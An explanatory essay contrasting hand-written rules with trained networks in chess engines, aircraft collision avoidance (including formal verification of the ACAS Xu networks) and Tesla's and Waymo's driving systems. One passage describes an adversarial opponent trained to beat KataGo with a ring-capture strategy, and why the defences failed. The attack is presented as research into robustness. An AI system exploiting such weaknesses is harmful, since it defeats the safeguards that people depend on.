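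Some users were unhappy with the removal. In a forum thread that Soszynski (2023) opened as *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, a programmer with the username amchess called it "a very bad idea". Amchess, who develops the Stockfish derivative ShashChess, accepted that the network was stronger but argued that the hand-written evaluation was already better than any human, and that its dozen or so factors matched the ones in strategy books. A programmer could switch a factor off to imitate a player who doesn't understand it, whereas Stockfish's own handicap mode just makes random mistakes, more of them at lower levels. Amchess also valued comparing the two evaluations, which showed how far human ideas went before something "inhuman" took over.

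Ronald de Man, who had ported NNUE to a related engine, gave the main reply under the username syzygy (2023). He pointed out that the hand-written evaluation was a lot of code and that ordinary Stockfish had never let users adjust its terms. Anyone who wanted to adjust them already needed a modified version, and could keep the old code there. If later changes to Stockfish made that difficult, he argued, it would only prove that removing the code had saved work. He said Stockfish's purpose was to be strong, and people who wanted a weaker or more adjustable engine could use another one.

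He was right that nobody lost access, since the old source code is public. By 2023 the printed table was also a poor guide to Stockfish's play, because it described an evaluation that the engine didn't use in most positions. But amchess had a point about comparison, and researchers have since used the terms from a 2016 version of Stockfish to study another engine's network.

### What people still write

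The current version, Stockfish 19, came out on 5 September 2026, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026). People still write its alpha-beta search and use Fishtest to test improvements. One refinement, highlighted in version 18, adjusts the network's scores during a game according to patterns found in the search.

People also decide what inputs the network receives. Stockfish's developers added inputs for which pieces are under threat in version 18, and for pairs of pawns in version 19. Threats and pawns were both headings in the old printed table, but training now sets how much they count. To produce the training scores, the developers had a strong network from the rival engine Leela Chess Zero rescore hundreds of billions of positions.

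Before Stockfish 16.1, the engine still used its hand-written evaluation, but only to score easily decided positions quickly. Version 16.1 replaced it with a second, smaller network. Version 19 removed that network because the engine played better without it.

For endings, users can add computed tables that cover positions with up to seven pieces. When a position is in the tables, the engine considers only moves that keep a win or a draw. These are the only positions where it doesn't have to estimate. The full set takes up about 17 terabytes and adds only a little strength in normal play.

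### Can a network learn to look ahead?

Stockfish looks ahead using hand-written code and scores positions using a trained network. Leela Chess Zero's network is much larger, and it suggests moves as well as scoring positions. A hand-written procedure called Monte Carlo tree search explores the suggestions, returning most often to moves that the network rates highly or that have led to good scores. The network is trained on the results of such searches. Even with the search switched off, it can pick a move in one pass, and it plays well.

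In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied how Leela's network plays well without search. The version they studied has 15 layers and 109 million weights, and without search it reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) measured ratings of 2099 to 2306 for the full network, depending on the time limit, with some deliberate randomness in the openings. Ruoss and colleagues trained another search-free network on Stockfish's evaluations, and it is about as strong as Leela's.

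Such a network might rely on many rules of thumb, or it might represent future moves internally. Leela's design makes the second idea testable, because the network keeps separate numbers for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a smaller version didn't. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its numbers for h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move, even though nothing happens on h4 until White's next turn.

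To test this, the researchers ran the network on a slightly altered board, copied its numbers for one square into the run on the real board, and measured how the probability of the right move changed. In the tenth layer, replacing the numbers for the square of White's second move had an average effect equivalent to cutting that probability from 50% to 13%. For the most influential unrelated square, the effect was equivalent to a cut from 50% to about 37%.

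They also found one connection, a single number among about 1.5 million of its kind, that carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, switching it off was enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18% or less. They then trained a small model to predict the square of White's second move from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

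This is good evidence that the network looks ahead in difficult tactical positions, the only kind the experiment covered. The experiment followed a single line of play and didn't recover the network's full method. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the seventh move in the sequence, counting both sides, and found a weak signal there. In a set of 609 puzzles with two promising lines, disturbing the squares of one line often made the network switch to the other, so it seems to take both lines into account. How it does this varies a lot with the type of position.

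### A right answer that the network drops

Sandmann and colleagues found that a network can look ahead without acting on the result. They worked out which move Leela would play if it stopped after each layer, and in many puzzles the right move ranked first partway through but not at the end. They collected 8,648 such cases. About 87% involved a sacrifice, and in about two thirds the network chose a quiet move instead. Jenner's tests gave much the same results as before, so the look-ahead was working.

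The researchers suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play, and they measured this preference with Stockfish's old hand-written terms, such as king safety and threats. Later layers did favour safer moves. When the researchers adjusted the network's internal numbers to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the dropped puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved. Editing a trained network this way is therefore possible, but it is less precise than changing the rook bonus in the old code.

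A more ordinary remedy is hand-written search, and with enough of it the full engine finds the dropped moves. In 97% of these puzzles, the network scores the position after the right move higher than the position after the move it suggested, so the search can correct the suggestion once it has tried the right move.

### When search doesn't help

KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, also combines a trained network with hand-written tree search, but the remedy failed there. In 2022 and 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent purely to beat KataGo. The opponent is poor at Go in general, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. Human experts can learn this strategy and use it without a computer's help.

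More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the opponent still won most games when KataGo searched ten million steps per move. Leela's search could rescue a move because the scores after that move were right. But KataGo's network scored the ring wrongly and kept rating the position as won until shortly before the capture, so the search was comparing wrong scores, as with the mistaken +1 in the alpha-beta example. The search could detect the danger only once it reached past the capture, and by then it was usually too late to save the stones.

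In 2024 some of the same researchers tested three defences. One added hand-made examples of the trap to KataGo's training, another ran repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and the third used a different kind of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none stopped a newly trained opponent. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same ring.

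## Aircraft collision avoidance: written rules, a computed table and a neural network

Large airliners carry a device that tells the pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. Engineers have built the part that chooses this advice as written rules, as a table that a program computes, and as neural networks trained to imitate that table. Wrong advice could kill hundreds of people, so researchers have tried to prove in advance what the networks will do.

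### The rules of TCAS II

The system with written rules is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), whose current version is TCAS II. Congress made it compulsory in the United States after mid-air collisions in California killed 144 people in 1978 and 82 in 1986, and large passenger and cargo aircraft now carry it worldwide. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains how TCAS selects its advice. The three worked at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which had helped develop TCAS and was by then working on a replacement.

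The program first extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines and estimates when they will be closest and how far apart they will be at that moment. If both the time and the distance are small, it raises an alert. It then calculates how much room a standard climb and a standard descent would each leave, assuming that the pilot reacts after five seconds, and picks the direction that leaves more. Finally, it picks the gentlest climb or descent that leaves enough room.

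These steps are easy to follow, but the details became very complex. Engineers added many special rules and settings to allow for noisy sensors, slow pilots and several intruders at once, and to decide when the program should strengthen, weaken or reverse its earlier advice.

On 1 July 2002, two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS had told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, so both aircraft descended. Reversing the advice to the second crew would have prevented the collision, but TCAS's rules did not allow it. Engineers later added a rule for this situation. Kochenderfer and his co-authors argue that the underlying problem remained, because the logic assumes that pilots respond in one particular way, and radar recordings show that they don't always.

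The rules also relied on the typical errors of one kind of radio beacon. Some TCAS units could use satellite positions to help track traffic, but they switched back to the beacon alone well before giving any advice. In *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) call the logic "difficult to modify" and say it does not easily accept new sources of position data. The logic also produced many needless alerts. In some situations, more than 80% of alerts came during normal procedures with no risk of collision, and planners expected aircraft to fly closer together in future.

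### Computing the advice

For the successor, ACAS X, engineers specified what good advice should achieve instead of writing the advice itself. They supplied a model that gives probabilities for how aircraft and pilots will move, and a list of penalties. A near mid-air collision has a very large penalty, while an alert, a reversal or a demand for a steeper climb has a small one. A program then finds the advice with the lowest expected penalty in each of up to 10 million situations and produces a table, which is a search-found component.

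The method is dynamic programming, which starts at the moment of a possible collision and works backwards. In a toy version with made-up numbers, height relative to the other aircraft comes in steps, and the two collide if they are level at the last moment. The penalty is 100 for a collision and 10 for each alert. Without an alert, the aircraft stays at its height 50% of the time, drifts up one step 25% of the time, and drifts down one step 25% of the time. After a "climb" alert, it rises one step 80% of the time, two steps 10% of the time, and not at all 10% of the time. A "descend" alert works the same way downwards.

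One second before the possible collision, the expected costs are:

| Height relative to the other aircraft | No alert | Climb | Descend | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps above | 0 | 10 | 20 | No alert, 0 |
| One step above | 25 | 10 | 90 | Climb, 10 |
| Level | 50 | 20 | 20 | Climb or descend, 20 |

For an aircraft flying level, doing nothing leads to a collision half the time, so the expected penalty is 0.5 × 100 = 50. Climbing has a penalty of 10 for the alert plus 0.1 × 100 for the cases where the aircraft fails to rise, for a total of 20. The values for heights below the other aircraft mirror those for heights above it.

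The program can now forget about the collision itself and use the last column to fill in the second before. For a level aircraft two seconds ahead, the sums are

no alert: 0.5 × 20 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 10 = 15

climb: 10 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 20 = 20.

So the best choice is to wait. The aircraft may drift up or down by itself, and the program can then send it further in the same direction.

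ACAS X also waits before alerting when two aircraft are at nearly the same height, although nobody wrote a rule telling it to. This surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, since TCAS has no such delay, but they could explain it once they looked at the model. In another simplified example, the program gives no alert in the last five seconds before a collision, which looks like a serious bug. It happens because pilots in that example's model always need exactly five seconds to respond, so an alert would incur a penalty and achieve nothing. A person can look up any entry in the table, but has to read the model and the penalties to find out why it is there.

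Kochenderfer and colleagues computed a table of about 300 megabytes in about 10 minutes on one thread of a desktop computer. Once a second, the onboard system estimates where the aircraft probably are and looks up the advice in the table. A manufacturer can update the system by loading a new table, without changing the code.

In the designers' simulations, the risk of a near mid-air collision with TCAS was 9.0% of the risk with no system, and with ACAS X it was 4.8%. ACAS X also gave 40% fewer alerts than TCAS overall, and 56% fewer when two aircraft were flying level 500 feet apart in height, which is normal and safe.

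The computed table did worse than TCAS when aircraft approached parallel runways, giving over a third more alerts. The engineers had not included such approaches in the model, so the program treated them like any other close encounter. They tuned the system over six rounds, each time changing what the program optimised and rerunning all the simulations. Retesting mattered because changing one penalty can alter advice anywhere in the table.

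### From two gigabytes to 45 small networks

ACAS Xu, the version for drones, can also advise turns. It chooses from five options: no alert (called "clear of conflict"), or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The choice depends on seven quantities, including the distance between the aircraft, their speeds and the previous advice. The table holds a score for each option at each of the 120 million points in a grid over these quantities, or 600 million numbers in total.

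The original table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers thinned it out by a factor of 180, but it still took up more than 2 gigabytes, and older aircraft computers need a version below about 120 megabytes. Certifying new hardware is slow and expensive, so Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) looked for a smaller substitute in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes gave different advice from the table at more than 6% of the grid points. A neural network with about 600,000 weights took up only 2.4 megabytes and differed at 2.02%.

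The best and second-best scores are often nearly equal, so a tiny error can swap them and change the advice. When trained with ordinary squared error, the network gave the same turn advice as the table only 72 to 74% of the time. The researchers wrote an asymmetric version that penalizes errors more heavily when they could change the order of the scores, and agreement rose to 90 to 94%.

The network was also 50 times slower than the table, which was a problem because the system may have to handle 30 intruders within a second. The team therefore trained 45 small networks with about 11,000 weights each, one for every combination of previous advice and time until the aircraft reach the same height. Only one network has to run in each situation, so the set was slightly faster than the table.

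They tested the results in 10 million simulated encounters.

| Version | Near mid-air collisions per million encounters | Chance of an alert | Chance of reversed advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 147 | 67% | 2.7% |
| First 45 networks | 185 | 57% | 4.8% |
| Final 45 networks | 145 | 65% | 3.1% |

The first set of networks increased near collisions by a quarter, and the researchers traced this to two causes. One was a penalty in the table for ending an alert while the aircraft are still on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other, which makes the table's scores jump suddenly. Networks produce smooth outputs and fit jumps badly, and trying to fit this one also made their other scores less accurate. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and used ordinary code to add it back to the networks' output.

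The networks were also harder to control than the table. Designers tune ACAS Xu with small written adjustments to the scores, for instance to stop it from ending a strong turn too early. These adjustments changed the table's advice as intended but had much less effect on the networks, because the lopsided training had widened the gap between the best score and the next. They worked properly only after the team retrained the networks to account for them.

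Julian and colleagues also tried to shrink the single large network by removing its weakest connections a few at a time and retraining it. This changed its advice in scattered places across the whole range of situations, as they had expected, because a weight in an early layer can affect every output.

The final networks led to slightly fewer near collisions than the table they imitate, but they reversed their advice more often. The table treats a situation between grid points as if it were at the nearest one, whereas a network interpolates smoothly between them.

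### Proving something about every input

Those gaps are also a concern. A program can check whether a table follows a simple rule by going through every entry, but a network accepts any distance, angle or speed, and even 10 million simulations leave most possible inputs untested. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a component meets its specification for every input the specification covers.

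Checking the entries one at a time doesn't show that following them keeps two aircraft apart. In 2015 Jeannin and colleagues studied that problem for an ACAS X table. *Reluplex*, the main work on verifying the networks, briefly describes their study as a search for regions from which a collision cannot occur.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2017) set out to prove properties of the 45 networks. Each network in their version has 300 ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with 0. Suppose a unit receives 2x − 5. If x lies between 0 and 2, this is always negative, so the unit is off and a proof can ignore it. If x can go up to 4, the unit is sometimes on and sometimes off, and the proof has to cover both cases. Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network reduces to linear equations, which the standard simplex method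 can handle, but 300 undecided units would give 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off.

Reluplex avoids checking most combinations of the units' two cases. While looking for an input that breaks the rule, it temporarily lets units hold impossible values. It repairs these one by one, and splits a unit into its two cases only after repairing it five times. Splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the others. If no case contains an input that breaks the rule, the rule holds for the entire range.

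One of the ten rules that the researchers tested says that if an intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network must not answer "clear of conflict". The lowest score wins in these networks, so in symbols the rule is:

```
If   1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800,  −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06,  ψ ≥ 3.10,
     v_own ≥ 980  and  v_int ≥ 960,
then score(clear) > min(score(weak left),  score(weak right),
                        score(strong left), score(strong right))
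```

Here ρ is the distance in feet, θ is the direction of the intruder in radians (0 is straight ahead), ψ is its heading relative to the drone's (π is head-on), and the speeds are in feet per second. Reluplex proved the rule for all 42 networks it was tested on, in just under 8 hours altogether. Six of the ten rules held wherever the researchers tested them, and the other four had mixed results:

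| Rule | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Held on 41, no answer on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| In the same situation, "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | Held on 1, failed on 35 | 23 hours |
| With a large gap in height, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Timed out |
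| With a large gap in height and "weak left" as the previous advice, it answers "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Failed | 11 hours |

The researchers blamed the 35 failures of the second rule on the rule itself. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, so "clear" can score badly after a turn even when the intruder is far away, and the researchers considered this acceptable. The last failure was a real error in the network. Reluplex found a specific situation in which the network differed from the table, confirming a discrepancy that had also appeared in simulations, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. When a proof fails, a person therefore still has to decide whether the specification or the component is wrong.

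Even if a rule holds, that may be weak evidence of safety. In the head-on rule, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at more than 1,900 feet per second. Unless they are at different heights, they will meet in less than a second, which is too soon for a correct answer to help.

Safety depends on whether a whole sequence of answers keeps the aircraft apart. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined this by working backwards from collisions through an approximate model of the flight. They assumed perfect sensors, a drone that follows every instruction instantly and an intruder that only flies straight. Even under these assumptions, the early networks did not always keep the aircraft apart.

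### How far verification reaches now

Checking single answers has become much faster, and most of the checks that once took hours are now routine. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 verification programs. The competition includes the same ten rules, applied to more of the networks, for a total of 186 checks with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three programs settled all of them, including the five that Reluplex couldn't. The rules held in 139 cases and failed in 47. The three programs needed between 2 and 4 seconds for the first check in the published list, though they ran on graphics processors.

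Much larger networks can be verified if the question is narrow enough. The competition's winner proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million weights, over 10,000 times as many as one of the aircraft networks. Each property concerned changes to the pixels of one photograph, sometimes to only one pixel. When so little can change, most units probably stay on or stay off, so there are few cases to check separately.

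The type of network also affects how many properties a program can settle. Two small image models in the competition use the transformer design, as language models do. They have fewer than 80,000 weights, but the winning program settled only 123 of the 200 properties tested on them, because transformers contain more complicated operations than a ReLU. Another program reported that all 200 properties hold. The organisers could not easily catch a mistake in that result, because the test's designers had removed cases with known counterexamples.

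Anyone can check a verifier's report of a failure by running the offending input through the network, but people have to trust the verifier when it reports that a rule holds. One established program gave 94 wrong or unsupported answers in the 2026 competition. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require a proof that others can check. Trust is also a question for Vibecheck, one of the three programs that settled all the aircraft checks, because its developers had an AI coding agent write it over two months. The organisers found no wrong answers from it.

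Size would be only part of the difficulty with a language model that has over a trillion weights. The rules for ACAS Xu are ranges of distances, angles and speeds, but it is unclear how anyone would write "don't mislead the user" as ranges of numbers.

### What certification asks for

Aviation authorities normally approve software by tracing requirements. Developers start with a requirement for the whole system, break it into more detailed ones, and link each of these to the lines of code that carry it out and the tests that check those lines. A reviewer can also check which requirement any line serves, which helps find code that does something nobody asked for. In TCAS, for example, a reviewer can point to the lines that compare the projected miss distance with a threshold.

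Nobody can trace the weights of a trained network to requirements in this way. Reluplex can prove that a network never outputs "clear" in a certain range, but no identifiable group of the network's roughly 13,000 weights carries out that requirement, and no single weight has a requirement of its own. A proof can replace the part of tracing that shows a component does what people asked for, but not the search for unwanted extras, because it covers only the situations that somebody thought to specify.

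In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) acknowledges that the behaviour of learned systems may be "difficult to describe fully through flow-down of requirements". It asks instead for evidence about how developers chose and labelled the training data, how well the model copes with unfamiliar conditions, and how operators will notice if its performance declines. Some tools may not need their own approval if people independently verify every output, which is also the principle behind computer-checked mathematics.

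These demands are still being developed. In November 2025 EASA proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 the agency released draft guidance for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft extends earlier versions to cover reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with no person present.

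Industry is writing its own standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has worked on it since 2019. The committee began with SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, an analysis of why existing standards can't be relied on to certify AI. In committee slides from August 2025, SAE International (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026. The standard was not published by then, and EUROCAE now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

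## Tesla and Waymo: written rules and trained networks in driving

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles and the regulator mostly acts after something has gone wrong, whereas aviation authorities want evidence before a system flies. It therefore matters a lot how easily people can find and fix a fault in a car's driving system. Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (FSD), which a human driver has to supervise, and runs a small driverless taxi service. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs a larger driverless taxi service. Tesla replaced most of its written driving rules with a trained network. Waymo also drives with a trained network, but a separate layer checks the network's plans.

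### From four modules to one network

Engineers traditionally split driving into four jobs, each done by a separate software module. Perception turns sensor readings into a list of objects, such as a cyclist 12 metres ahead moving to the right. Prediction estimates where each object will go. Planning picks a path and speed for the car, and control turns the plan into steering, braking and acceleration. People can read what each module passes to the next. If the car brakes late, an engineer can see whether perception missed the cyclist or prediction got the cyclist's path wrong.

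These hand-offs also lose information. If designers describe a cyclist only by position, speed and direction, the planning module doesn't receive the information that the cyclist is looking over one shoulder. In end-to-end training, gradients from the final driving error flow back through every stage to the part that processes the images, so training determines what information each stage passes on. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, who points out that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, not an architecture. Engineers can train a system end to end and still keep separate modules in it.

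Tesla switched from written rules to trained networks with version 12 of FSD. According to InsideEVs, Elon Musk said while demonstrating it that version 11 had more than 300,000 lines of C++ code and that version 12 had "basically none of that". The release notes, which Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving* reproduces, give the same number, but only for driving on city streets. Tesla kept using written commands on highways until the end of September 2024, Fortune (2025) reported. The company has published neither version's code, so outsiders can't check the figure.

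Some written code remains around the network. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy (2025), mentions explicit triggers that select unusual recordings from customers' cars for training. Ordinary software presumably also connects the network to the cameras, brakes and driver's controls.

### The stop sign

In October 2020 Tesla gave some of its cars a "rolling stop" function, which let them pass a stop sign without stopping. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a filing with the US road safety regulator, contains Tesla's description of the conditions. In outline, the rule was:

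```
if   the driver has switched the function on
and  the car is approaching an all-way stop
and  its speed is below 5.6 mph
and  it detects no relevant moving cars near the intersection
and  it detects no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby
and  visibility is sufficient
and  every road into the intersection has a limit of 30 mph or less
then continue at 0.1 to 5.6 mph
else stop completely
```

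Tesla met the regulator twice in January 2022 to discuss the function and decided the day after the second meeting to disable it. The recall covered 53,822 cars, and the remedy was an over-the-air software update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the function, and Musk wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues", according to Claims Journal (2022).

Anyone who reads the seven conditions can predict fairly well when the car will roll through a stop sign. That prediction depends on the car's perception, because a car that fails to detect a cyclist can meet all seven. Tesla had written precise instructions for breaking a traffic law, but their readability helped only people with access to the code. The function had been on public roads for almost 15 months before the first meeting in the filing's chronology.

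Version 12 had no such list of conditions, but its network had learned from human driving, and the demonstration car still slowed at a stop sign and crossed the painted line without stopping. Elluswamy, who was in the car, said that, according to Tesla's data, only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs.

At that rate, 10,000 recordings of drivers at stop signs would contain about 50 full stops. A network that imitates these drivers will roll through stop signs, and this will be correct by the standard of its training. To get 5,000 full stops for training, engineers would have to search about a million recordings.

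| Step | Written function | Version 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Find the behaviour | Look up the function and read its conditions | Watch the car roll through stop signs, then look for the cause in the training data |
| Change it | Switch the function off | Add examples of full stops or penalise rolling, then retrain |
| Confirm the change | Check that no code still calls the function, then test at stop signs | Test at many stop signs, and test other driving too, since retraining can alter it |

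Tesla could promise owners that later releases would not contain the written function. After retraining a network, a company can only report how often the car stopped in tests. It could also add a written rule on top of the network that makes the car stop at every stop sign it detects, but this would restore a little of the code the company had removed.

### Why Tesla gave up code that was easier to debug

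Elluswamy grants that the modular system was much easier to debug. His main reason for abandoning it is that people can't write down what they want from a driver. In one of his examples, a large puddle lies on a two-way road. A car should normally stay out of the oncoming lane, but if the driver can see far ahead and nobody is coming, it makes sense to go around the puddle. A programmer would have to assign numbers to the unpleasantness of driving through the puddle and the risk of using the oncoming lane, and both would change with speed, visibility and the size of the puddle.

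He also doubts that anyone can define a good interface between perception and planning. In one of his videos, the car waits for the last of several chickens to cross a road. In another, it backs up and goes around some geese standing in a puddle. To write an interface that covers both cases, a programmer would need a category for what a bird intends to do.

These are good examples, but the stop sign is a good counterexample. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes Elluswamy's view that, from human data, "the robots learn values that are aligned with what humans value", but human drivers evidently don't value full stops. Copying good drivers may be the best method available where people can't state the rule. The law on stop signs is short and clear, but the system learned drivers' habit of not stopping fully by imitating them.

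The sheer size of the input makes the network hard to understand. Wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025) reproduces Elluswamy's estimate. Seven cameras record 36 frames a second at 5 million pixels each, and the network may need 30 seconds of history. If it handles the images in patches of 5 by 5 pixels, that gives

7 × 36 × 5,000,000 × 30 / 25 ≈ 1.5 billion patches.

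Elluswamy counts about 2 billion inputs to the network, including maps, sound and motion data. From these the network produces two outputs, the next steering and acceleration commands. With so many inputs, the network can easily learn a false connection during training. In the 2026 talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy gives the example of a car that brakes because tree branches are shaking.

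### Looking at what the network reports

Tesla addresses concerns about opacity by having the same network produce outputs that people can read. Engineers can have it output the positions of vehicles, the state of traffic lights or the edges of the road. It can also build a three-dimensional model of the scene in about 220 milliseconds, or explain a decision in words. If the car parks too close to another one, an engineer can check whether the model misplaced the other car.

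Elluswamy's 2026 claim that this is how Tesla can "make guarantees" about rare situations is too strong. In the 2025 talk he called everything except the driving commands auxiliary, and a network can correctly report that a road is blocked and still drive the car into it. Similarly, Leela's chess network found the right move in its middle layers but then chose a different one. Wrong reports are more useful as clues to mistakes than correct reports are as evidence that the car will act on them.

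Tesla therefore also tests the driving itself. When a car passed too close to someone walking a dog at night, the human driver intervened. Engineers later ran newer software on the same scene in a simulator, and it gave the pedestrian more room. The simulator generates all the camera views and responds to the car's steering, and engineers can add a vehicle that suddenly cuts in. Because the simulator is another trained network, its tests are only as reliable as its simulation of how roads and people behave.

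Elluswamy argues that one large network also avoids a problem with modular systems, where fixing one thing breaks another, because engineers can train the network on all the difficult cases at once. He adds that they still need good tests to catch such breakages. Adjusting Leela's network had side effects, which suggests why those tests are needed.

### Waymo's trained driver and its checker

Waymo's cars don't run on a mass of hand-written rules either, although many Tesla enthusiasts believe they do. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets out a model with three parts that engineers train together, end to end:

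- A fast part combines cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) and locates objects precisely.
- A slower part, a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead and the lane beside it is clear, this part can suggest a different route.
- A decoder uses both to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path for the car.

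The parts of Waymo's model pass each other learned numbers that nobody designed, as in Tesla's network. But the model also has to produce a readable list of objects, their attributes and the layout of the road, which engineers can compare with what was really there. Tesla's network can produce much the same information, but Waymo also uses it while the car is driving, to check each path before the car follows it.

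Waymo calls this validation layer "non-negotiable" in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The layer tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and can reject it. Waymo describes the layer as "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and techniques inspired by generative AI. The company doesn't explain which checks people wrote and which ones training produced, so an outsider can't tell how much of the layer anyone could read.

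Waymo's vice president Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that the purely end-to-end systems the company had tried did not meet its safety bar (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends also favour a company with Waymo's head start. Understanding AI suggests that both sides may exaggerate the difference. Wayve, a British company that advertises a single network, shows a "safety expert sub-system" in its diagram but says little about how it works.

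### What a written checker can catch

A fully written checker is easier to reason about. Suppose a car is travelling at speed v behind another at speed u. The checker assumes that its own car takes t seconds to react and can then brake at a rate of at least b, while the car in front might brake at a rate of up to B. The car behind can stop in time if

gap ≥ v × t + v² / 2b − u² / 2B.

With both cars at 20 metres per second, a reaction time of half a second, b = 5 and B = 8, the gap must be at least 10 + 40 − 25 = 25 metres. The checker rejects any plan that brings the car closer, regardless of how the planner produced it. Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving systems, has published a more detailed rule of this kind, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. People can read such a rule, change one number in it and prove that it prevents rear-end collisions under its assumptions.

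The result depends heavily on those assumptions. If the object ahead is stationary, u is 0 and the car needs 50 metres. If perception doesn't report the object, the checker has no gap to measure and approves the plan. The formula also doesn't test whether the lane is open. A car can easily stop for a traffic cone across an empty lane, but it can also easily drive past it.

Companies place such code at different points. According to a forum post, *AI in Tesla's FSD/Robottaxi and Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson"* (2025), Mobileye keeps separate modules, trains some of them end to end and joins them with ordinary code where engineers can insert restrictions. Comma.ai, which sells an add-on driver-assistance device, puts its checks at the end. A reader's comment below the Understanding AI article describes a separate processor that checks the messages between Comma's trained system and the car. The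 commenter says only this processor needs hardware validation to a high standard, so the main computer can be ordinary consumer electronics. A checker at this point can limit how sharply the car steers, but it has very little information about the road.

### Closed lanes

Waymo's cars drove into freeway lanes closed for construction 13 times in spring 2026, six times in Phoenix in April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on one day in May, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. Waymo stopped its freeway rides and in June recalled 3,871 cars.

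More incidents followed after Waymo resumed freeway rides. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the repeated entries an "imminent hazard to public safety". The order covered only California, but Waymo extended the pause to the rest of the country.

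Later that month Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One was for cars entering closed freeway lanes, which had happened 11 times. Waymo had no final fix for this problem when it filed the recall (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). The other was for cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that Waymo had already sent out an update for that problem.

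Three months earlier, Waymo had used a police officer's hand signals as an example of what its vision-language model is good for. The cause could be the model, but it could also be perception, planning, the validation layer or the way they work together.

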